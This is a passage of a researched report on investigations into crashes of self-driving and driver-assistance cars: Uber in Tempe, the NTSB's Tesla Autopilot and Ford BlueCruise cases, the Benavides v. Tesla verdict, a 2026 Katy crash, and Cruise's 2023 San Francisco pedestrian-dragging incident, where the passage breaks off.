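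(impact speed)² = 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 60

The car would then have hit her at about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 to 18 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph, with about a fifth of the energy. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and the calculation ignores the limit on jerk. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than it had. If the car had respected that limit, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. To make the impact much less severe, Uber would have had to relax the limit on jerk as well as drop its rule.

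### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking systems, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

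Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results probably overstate the system's performance slightly, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling just above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to help a pedestrian. But independent evidence supports them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

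The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In this respect, Uber's test car was less safe than the one Volvo sold to the public. The change broke no federal standard, because none required automatic emergency braking.

### The safety operator and the people who supervised her

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own braking was limited, so the operator was the main protection against a crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

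An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. Allowing for the bend the car had just left, the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the first loop that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That description is imperfect because she deliberately put on a television programme, but dozens of uneventful trips had probably made the risk seem small.

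Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but seems never to have looked at the footage. The company said that managers made random checks, but it couldn't document how often. It admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy said that using a phone while driving would lead to dismissal. The company therefore knew that some operators used their phones and had reason to suspect that it hadn't caught them all.

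Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a driver, who watched the road, and a second person in the passenger seat, who noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told the NTSB that this change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. This is the clearest example in the investigation of Uber giving up a safeguard to test more. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to notice if she used a phone.

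### A company without a safety plan

Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people at the time, including 254 operators in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG had a system safety engineering team but no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for deciding when they should stop.

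Uber largely failed to enforce some of its policies. It required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but it never tested this operator, even after Herzberg's death. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but it treated the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other aims.

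In place of a safety plan, Uber had a list of company "norms", including "We make bold bets. Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." That is good advice when failures cost only money, but Jason Levine, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* that these were "life and death consequences" and "not video game reset buttons for software developers." Still, the list is weak evidence of how engineers made particular decisions, and it began with a promise to do the right thing.

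### What Waymo's lawsuit adds

A lawsuit over trade secrets produced more direct evidence of how Uber's leaders thought about speed. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken confidential files when he left Google and that Uber had bought his new company to get them. The case went to trial in February 2018, the month before the crash.

CBS News reported that in private messages shown at the trial, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, agreed with Levandowski in February 2016 that second place is the first loser. Levandowski later wrote that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find". Kalanick had also said that Uber had to be the first to launch a self-driving ride service to survive, according to Fortune (2018).

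In opening statements, Waymo's lawyers claimed that Kalanick had decided that "winning was more important than obeying the law" and had urged staff to find "cheat codes" to speed up development, The Drive reported. Kalanick testified that he had not hired Levandowski to obtain trade secrets, Levine and Somerville reported. The companies settled within days, with Uber giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million, so no jury ruled on the claims. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google, but that has no direct bearing on how Uber tested its cars.

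The messages show that Uber's leaders saw self-driving as a race the company had to win. They do not show that anyone ordered staff to neglect safety, and a "shortcut" could just as well mean a business deal. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick stepped down the following month, both before the company went from two operators to one. At most, the messages make it easier to believe that the pressure to catch up with Waymo continued under their successors.

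### Arizona's part

Uber had brought test cars to Arizona after a 2016 dispute with California over permits. A 2015 order by Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, let companies test without applying, and Uber did not apply. The order also created an oversight committee, which met twice. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a committee representative told investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". Neither the committee nor the state's agencies had collected safety information from the companies.

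Eight days after the crash, Ducey ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing. The suspension did not change the state's testing rules, and in November 2019 the NTSB noted that any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

The board made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary.
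- NHTSA should also evaluate these assessments and judge whether the safeguards are adequate, including the monitoring of operators.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
- Arizona should have a group of experts review each application before it grants a permit.
- The association of state motor vehicle officials should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
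- Uber should finish building a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's standing arrangements for safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

Voluntary reporting had left gaps. Sixteen developers had filed a self-assessment by then, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them.

### What Uber changed before it sold the unit

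Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It commissioned an outside review of its safety culture and carried out its own. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had changed nearly everything that the NTSB would later criticise. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed action suppression, let the system brake to soften an impact, and raised the limit on jerk fourfold, to 20 m/s³. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars.

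Uber also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system should have priority. The obstacles were real, but the companies overcame them in nine months. Uber could presumably have done this before the crash if it had been willing to postpone some testing.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since engineers who have spent months studying one crash should be able to write software that avoids it. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But it had tested the new software at 25 mph on a one-mile loop, with few of the conditions that might have triggered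 false alarms in Tempe.

In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Four months later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. The sale came before 2024, the date by which Uber had expected to complete its safety management system, so nobody can say whether its reforms would have lasted once it resumed testing at scale.

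### The operator's fault and the company's

Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog California (2019). In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB also put the operator first, naming as the probable cause her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls this ranking "highly surprising" because the board had accepted that people are very bad at monitoring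 automation.

There is a good case for blaming Vasquez. She knew the rule against phones, had completed three weeks of training, and was the only person who could stop the car. Poor supervision may explain why she expected to get away with watching television, but it doesn't excuse her, since most operators in dull jobs presumably didn't do the same.

But the case against Uber is stronger. Volvo's simulation suggests that the car's original brakes would probably have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking at her phone. An attentive operator was therefore only one of the safeguards that could have prevented her death, and Uber had removed or weakened most of the others. Uber's decisions also affected its whole fleet, not just the car Vasquez was operating. If Uber had replaced her, the next operator would have worked the same long, uneventful shifts alone, with a camera that managers rarely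 checked. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and accused Uber itself of automation complacency for dropping the second operator because testing was going well.

The NTSB's findings don't criticise Uber for updating its software too often. Most concern things Uber could have done while updating just as often, such as checking the videos or planning for jaywalkers. The exception is the decision to remove the second operator, which Uber itself connected to putting more cars on the road.

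## Investigations and trials after crashes with driver assistance engaged

Customers who use driver assistance (Level 2) do much the same job as Uber's safety operator in Tempe, but they are untrained and only the car monitors them. Between 2016 and 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes in which a Tesla was running Autopilot and its driver was not watching properly. It later investigated two in which a Ford was running BlueCruise. Ford already used a camera to monitor the driver and allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways, which were the main safeguards the board had urged on Tesla. The Ford crashes therefore help show how much those safeguards achieve.

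### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot engaged on US-27A, a divided highway near Williston, Florida. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man.

The car's records contain no sign that it detected the truck, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car gave no warning and did not brake. Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the vehicle in front, with steering that kept the car in its lane. A separate emergency braking system was designed to detect slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. Tesla had not designed either system to handle traffic crossing the car's path. This was normal at the time. None of the dozen manufacturers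 NHTSA asked said that its emergency braking could handle crossing traffic in any model up to 2016.

The driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck, on a straight road in clear daylight. He had last touched the controls nearly two minutes earlier, to raise his cruising speed, and he did not brake or steer. The board found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and could not determine why he wasn't paying attention.

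Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, which have entry and exit ramps instead of junctions. US-27A has junctions and private driveways. The car had the map data to tell these roads apart, but Tesla used the data mainly to limit speed. Its software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the driver cruise at up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, he had used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road that the software classed as non-preferred, where it only capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit.

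The board concluded that drivers would keep misusing such systems outside their operational design domain (ODD) unless the systems prevented it. One member, Christopher Hart, added that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A "is arguably a highway", and that very few owners read manuals. He also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead ordinary drivers to believe they did not need to pay attention.

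The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and ignore Tesla's guidance.

### How a car checks that someone is watching

The Williston car monitored the driver's attention by measuring steering-wheel torque, the turning force that a driver's hands apply to the wheel. The weight of the hands is enough to register. Above 45 mph, the car showed its first warning after one to five minutes without torque, depending on conditions. If the driver did nothing, it sounded a chime and then a louder one, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane. The driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel. At 45 mph or below, the car gave no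 warning except on sharper curves.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. It showed him seven visual warnings, and six of these were followed by a chime. He always touched the wheel before a second chime. This in effect satisfied the warning system Tesla had built, but he did not follow the manual, which told him to keep his hands on the wheel at all times.

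Besides the long intervals, the NTSB criticized the use of steering-wheel torque to measure engagement. It called torque a "poor surrogate" because driving depends mostly on sight, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. The board named models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that, like Tesla's, relied on torque.

In September 2016, less than five months after the crash, Tesla used a software update to change the warnings across its whole fleet. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three behind another car. Autopilot's steering also switched off for up to an hour once a driver triggered three rounds of alerts. A traditional carmaker could hardly have changed so many cars so quickly. But the update kept torque on the steering wheel as the measure of attention. The delay before a warning was also still long, since a car at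 74 mph covers almost two and a half miles in two minutes. A United Nations regulation adopted around the same time required a warning after 15 seconds.

Another way to check that drivers are paying attention is to point a camera at them. General Motors' Super Cruise, available on the 2018 Cadillac CT6, tracks the driver's head position with a small camera on the steering column, which uses infrared light so that it works in the dark. Other systems also track the eyes. The software works out which zone the driver is facing, such as the road or the centre screen, and starts a timer when that zone isn't the road. If the timer runs out, the car warns the driver.

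Tracking where a driver is looking comes much closer to measuring attention than sensing torque on the steering wheel does. It still can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, and someone has to decide how much looking away is too much.

### Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang was driving to work at Apple in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steered the car into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp, on US-101 in Mountain View, California. The car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a barrier, at 70.8 mph. JD Supra reports that the attenuator was already damaged and no longer worked. Two other vehicles then hit the Tesla. Huang, who was 38, died.

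Huang had been playing a game on his phone during the trip, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020). The NTSB blamed Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by the game. It also criticised the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver, according to ISHN.

Measured by steering torque, Huang was far more engaged than the Williston driver. The NTSB's 2018 preliminary report stated that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, though not in the final six. The report also stated that the car sped up from 62 mph in the last three seconds and never braked.

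Huang's crash also shows a limit to restricting such systems by type of road. It happened on US-101, a freeway with ramps and no crossing traffic, which is the kind of road where Tesla told people to use Autopilot. A rule confining the system to such roads could have prevented the Williston crash but not Huang's.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston almost three years earlier. Tesla had since shortened its warning intervals but had not yet restricted Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, which might have helped. The fourth crash, in Culver City, California, killed nobody. The NTSB wrote in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that the drivers in all four crashes were distracted and not properly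 supervising the car.

### What the board asked for, and the replies

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers that sold Level 2 systems limit each system to the conditions they had designed it for and find a more effective way to sense whether the driver was engaged. The six were Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo.

At the Mountain View hearing in February 2020, Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said that five of the six carmakers had responded favourably and that Tesla had not responded in almost two and a half years. A favourable reply doesn't prove that a company changed its cars, and Tesla did alter its warnings without writing back. Still, the older carmakers were at least willing to discuss the hazard with investigators.

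Tesla eventually responded to the first recommendation by saying that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. This is consistent with SAE's definitions, but it relies on drivers knowing the system's limits, and the board had concluded that the Williston driver did not understand them.

Sumwalt wanted companies to stop enabling drivers "to pretend that they have driverless cars", Beene and Levin (2020) reported. He also criticized NHTSA. The NTSB had asked it to verify that manufacturers limited their systems to suitable conditions, and NHTSA had replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method", according to the NTSB. In 2020 the board also recommended that NHTSA examine Autopilot for defects and develop a standard for monitoring drivers. NHTSA later investigated, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled Autopilot over how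 well it kept drivers engaged. There is still no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems or for driver monitoring, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### The BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es driving hands-free on BlueCruise hit stationary cars on interstate highways at night. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is the final report on both crashes.

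| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Ford's speed | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Deaths | Driver of the stationary car | Drivers of two stationary cars |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking at the car's infotainment screen | Probably using a phone, while impaired |
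| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

In each case, another car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle moments before the crash, which suggests that an attentive driver had a chance of avoiding the collision. But the car ahead had also hidden the obstacle until it swerved, which made the situation harder for both the software and the driver. The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. A recent federal standard covers such situations, but it came too late to apply to these cars.

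Ford's camera failed in a different way in each crash. In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away, and each brief glance back at the road restarted the warning timer. Suppose a system warns after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second will watch the road only 11% of the time and never get a warning. The obvious fix is to add up the time spent looking away over a longer period, and the board called for manufacturers to evaluate such prolonged patterns.

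The system in the Philadelphia car could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held up in the same line of sight. The NTSB tested this with a driver holding a phone upright in the same car model, and concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone in a distracting way without receiving an alert.

The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond because she was distracted and impaired by alcohol, and perhaps further impaired by cannabis. Her speed also contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed management system with BlueCruise, which let her drive 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A car has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy at 72 mph as at 45 mph. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda was drunk, which may have contributed to that crash.

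Ford also let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. That is hard to defend in a car that lets people drive hands-free, although the board didn't find that it caused either crash.

The NTSB asked Ford to reduce speeding under BlueCruise and improve driver attention, and again urged the government to set federal standards. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, KTVZ reported. The first part of that reply does not address the NTSB's complaint, which was about the design.

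These findings make it harder to treat Tesla as reckless and older carmakers as careful. Ford had confined hands-free driving to roads without crossing traffic, the hazard that killed the drivers in Williston and Delray Beach. It also monitored drivers' attention with a camera, which is a better method than sensing their hands on the steering wheel. But its software was so lenient that a distracted driver could pass the check, much as the Williston driver passed Tesla's steering-wheel check.

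The camera gave investigators better evidence. They had data on where the San Antonio driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash, whereas in Williston they never learned why the driver wasn't watching the road.

### From one crash to a whole fleet

NHTSA and the NTSB both examined the Williston crash and reached different but compatible conclusions. In January 2017, NHTSA closed an inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas without finding a defect. Eight months later, the NTSB named the design of Autopilot as a contributing factor. Their conclusions differed because NHTSA was considering whether the cars had a defect in design or performance, while the NTSB was trying to explain why a man had died and how to prevent similar deaths.

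Investigators can prove a lot about a design from a single crash. Every Tesla with the same software as the Williston car had the same warning intervals, and every Ford with the same software as the San Antonio car let a brief glance restart the timer. A company should not wait for more deaths before acting on such facts.

Investigators cannot tell from one car how often drivers exploit the system's weaknesses, or how many crashes the system prevents by steering for someone who would have been distracted anyway. Answering those questions requires counts of crashes and miles for comparable drivers with and without the system. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report both crashes and miles. Tesla publishes its own crash statistics, but comparisons based on them have serious problems. Researchers can also put cameras in ordinary people's cars and record how they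 drive, as a Virginia Tech team was already doing in 2017 with Level 2 vehicles from five manufacturers.

Investigation counts also cannot show whether Tesla or Ford is safer. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into crashes in which it suspected that a Tesla's driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. That number is alarming, but Tesla has sold many cars with these systems and its customers use them heavily. Companies also differ in how readily they learn about crashes. The data that Fords sent to the company did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and the NTSB found that manufacturers were slow to learn of crashes and that there were discrepancies in what they reported. A company that collects less data may look safer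 because it misses more crashes.

Investigators also depend on the manufacturer for much of their evidence. No commercial tool could read the Williston car's data, so the NTSB needed Tesla and its proprietary software. The board concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. In the Tempe investigation, by contrast, it could compare Uber's records with Volvo's.

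### Benavides v. Tesla

Trials can supply evidence that the NTSB does not, because plaintiffs can demand a company's documents and question its staff under oath. Courts also assign blame, which the NTSB avoids. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither victim had any connection with Tesla or had agreed to rely on its software.

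Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road it wasn't suited to, and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The NTSB had made similar criticisms after the Williston crash. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blamed the crash on McGee's negligence rather than any fault in the design. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and that he had accepted responsibility.

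In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mostly at fault but assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

The jury assigned the larger share of fault to the driver and a substantial share to Tesla, which seems reasonable, whatever one thinks of the punitive award. Tesla's defence is serious. Its manual and the car itself told drivers to pay attention, and a person who takes his eyes off the road at 62 mph to find a phone is plainly at fault. In a car without driver assistance, he would have carried the whole blame. But a warning is weaker protection once the company that issued it knows that people disregard it. By 2019 Tesla had known for years that some drivers did, because the NTSB had described the problem after the Williston crash and asked for a technical remedy.

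Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups filed briefs on its side on 9 July:

- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as described in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only the $43 million, that would bring them down to about $129 million.
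- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

The Chamber's objection has some merit, because most carmakers in 2019 did not limit where drivers could use Level 2 systems. But General Motors already sold one that worked only on mapped highways, so Tesla could have done the same. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

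The verdict concerns one crash, so it doesn't establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, and the death of a young woman beside a parked car was bound to influence the jury. But if the judgment stands, a carmaker that relies on warnings alone will have to expect to pay large damages when drivers ignore them, even where no regulation requires more than warnings.

### Katy, 2026

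On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving system. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replied within days that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it even after the crash.

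The available data support Elluswamy on the main point. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reported.

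On this evidence, the Katy crash is a better example of an unreliable first account than of a driver who stopped watching while the software made a mistake. The driver correctly said that the system was on, but he left out the most important fact, which was that he had pressed the accelerator. Investigators have not explained why he did. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which happens in ordinary cars too, or he may have pressed it deliberately.

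Two federal investigations of the fatal Tesla crash in Texas remain open. One is by NHTSA's special crash investigations unit, which takes on more than 100 unusual or significant crashes a year. The other is by the NTSB, which is examining driver engagement and the system's performance and expects to determine a probable cause 12 to 24 months after opening its inquiry, according to TTNews' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. That would be mid-2027 at the earliest, and by then Tesla will probably have replaced the version of the software that was in the car.

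## Cruise's San Francisco crash and what the company told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told the state about the dragging.

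Most of the public evidence comes from a review that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise then released the firm's report, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). A review like this can draw on private messages that outsiders would normally need a court order to see, but the client decides what the reviewers examine. Quinn Emanuel studied what Cruise told officials. It did not assess whether Cruise's cars or safety processes were good enough, and it did not interview the officials. Because Cruise paid for the review, the findings are most credible where they reflect badly on the company.

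### The push to expand in 2023

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. By 2023, Cruise and Waymo together had hundreds of taxis in the city. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who originated the safety standard UL 4600, reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes.

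In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission gave Cruise and Waymo wider permission to charge the public for rides. A week later, a Cruise taxi went through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The California DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planned to open in Los Angeles and other cities.

Cruise needed the DMV's permission to expand its San Francisco fleet, and the agency's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss the expansion. Cruise now also had to explain the worst crash in its history to the DMV.

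### The collision

The woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise taxi and a Nissan, side by side, had just got a green light. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed in front of the taxi.

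The taxi had tracked her correctly up to the first impact. While she crossed its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the taxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

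Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, and people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then about another second to brake from that speed.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that this comparison starts too late. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect that person, but the taxi more than doubled its speed. A driver who had slowed down would have had more time to react. Koopman adds that the industry promises faster reactions than a human's, so it is a weak defence to say that a person would have hit her too.

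Exponent's figures support him on the reaction time. The pedestrian landed 21.5 feet ahead of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. If the taxi had requested full braking at that instant, it would just have avoided her. It began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, having slowed by only 0.5 mph. No real system reacts instantly, so it would be harsh to judge the taxi on this alone. But the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision, and Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the taxi had reacted to that first impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's braking figures, and Cruise released the annex with much of the supporting analysis blacked out.

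### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It moved off again a twentieth of a second later.

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The aim of pulling over was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car standing in traffic is a hazard to others. Koopman suspects that Cruise was also responding to complaints about blocked streets, though the review does not confirm this.

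The taxi pulled over because it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. To work out where it had been hit, the system used the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

A mistake in the taxi's map also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move even after a side impact. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the taxi's position as a proper stopping place. If either error had been corrected, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was.

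The software did not recognize that anyone was under the taxi. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 feet because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

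The taxi had contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Staff connected within about five seconds, when the taxi was already dragging her. If Cruise had required its cars to stay put after any collision that might involve a person until a human had looked, the taxi would not have dragged her, whatever its sensors missed, though Cruise's cars would have blocked some more lanes.

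As with Uber's car in Tempe, investigators found no hardware or software fault. The taxi worked as designed, but the design handled the situation badly. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into the next lane.

### What Cruise knew, and what it told the press

Several of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging that night. One at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. A remote operator later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over. Cruise did not interview the operators until 10 October. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, knew about the dragging before midnight.

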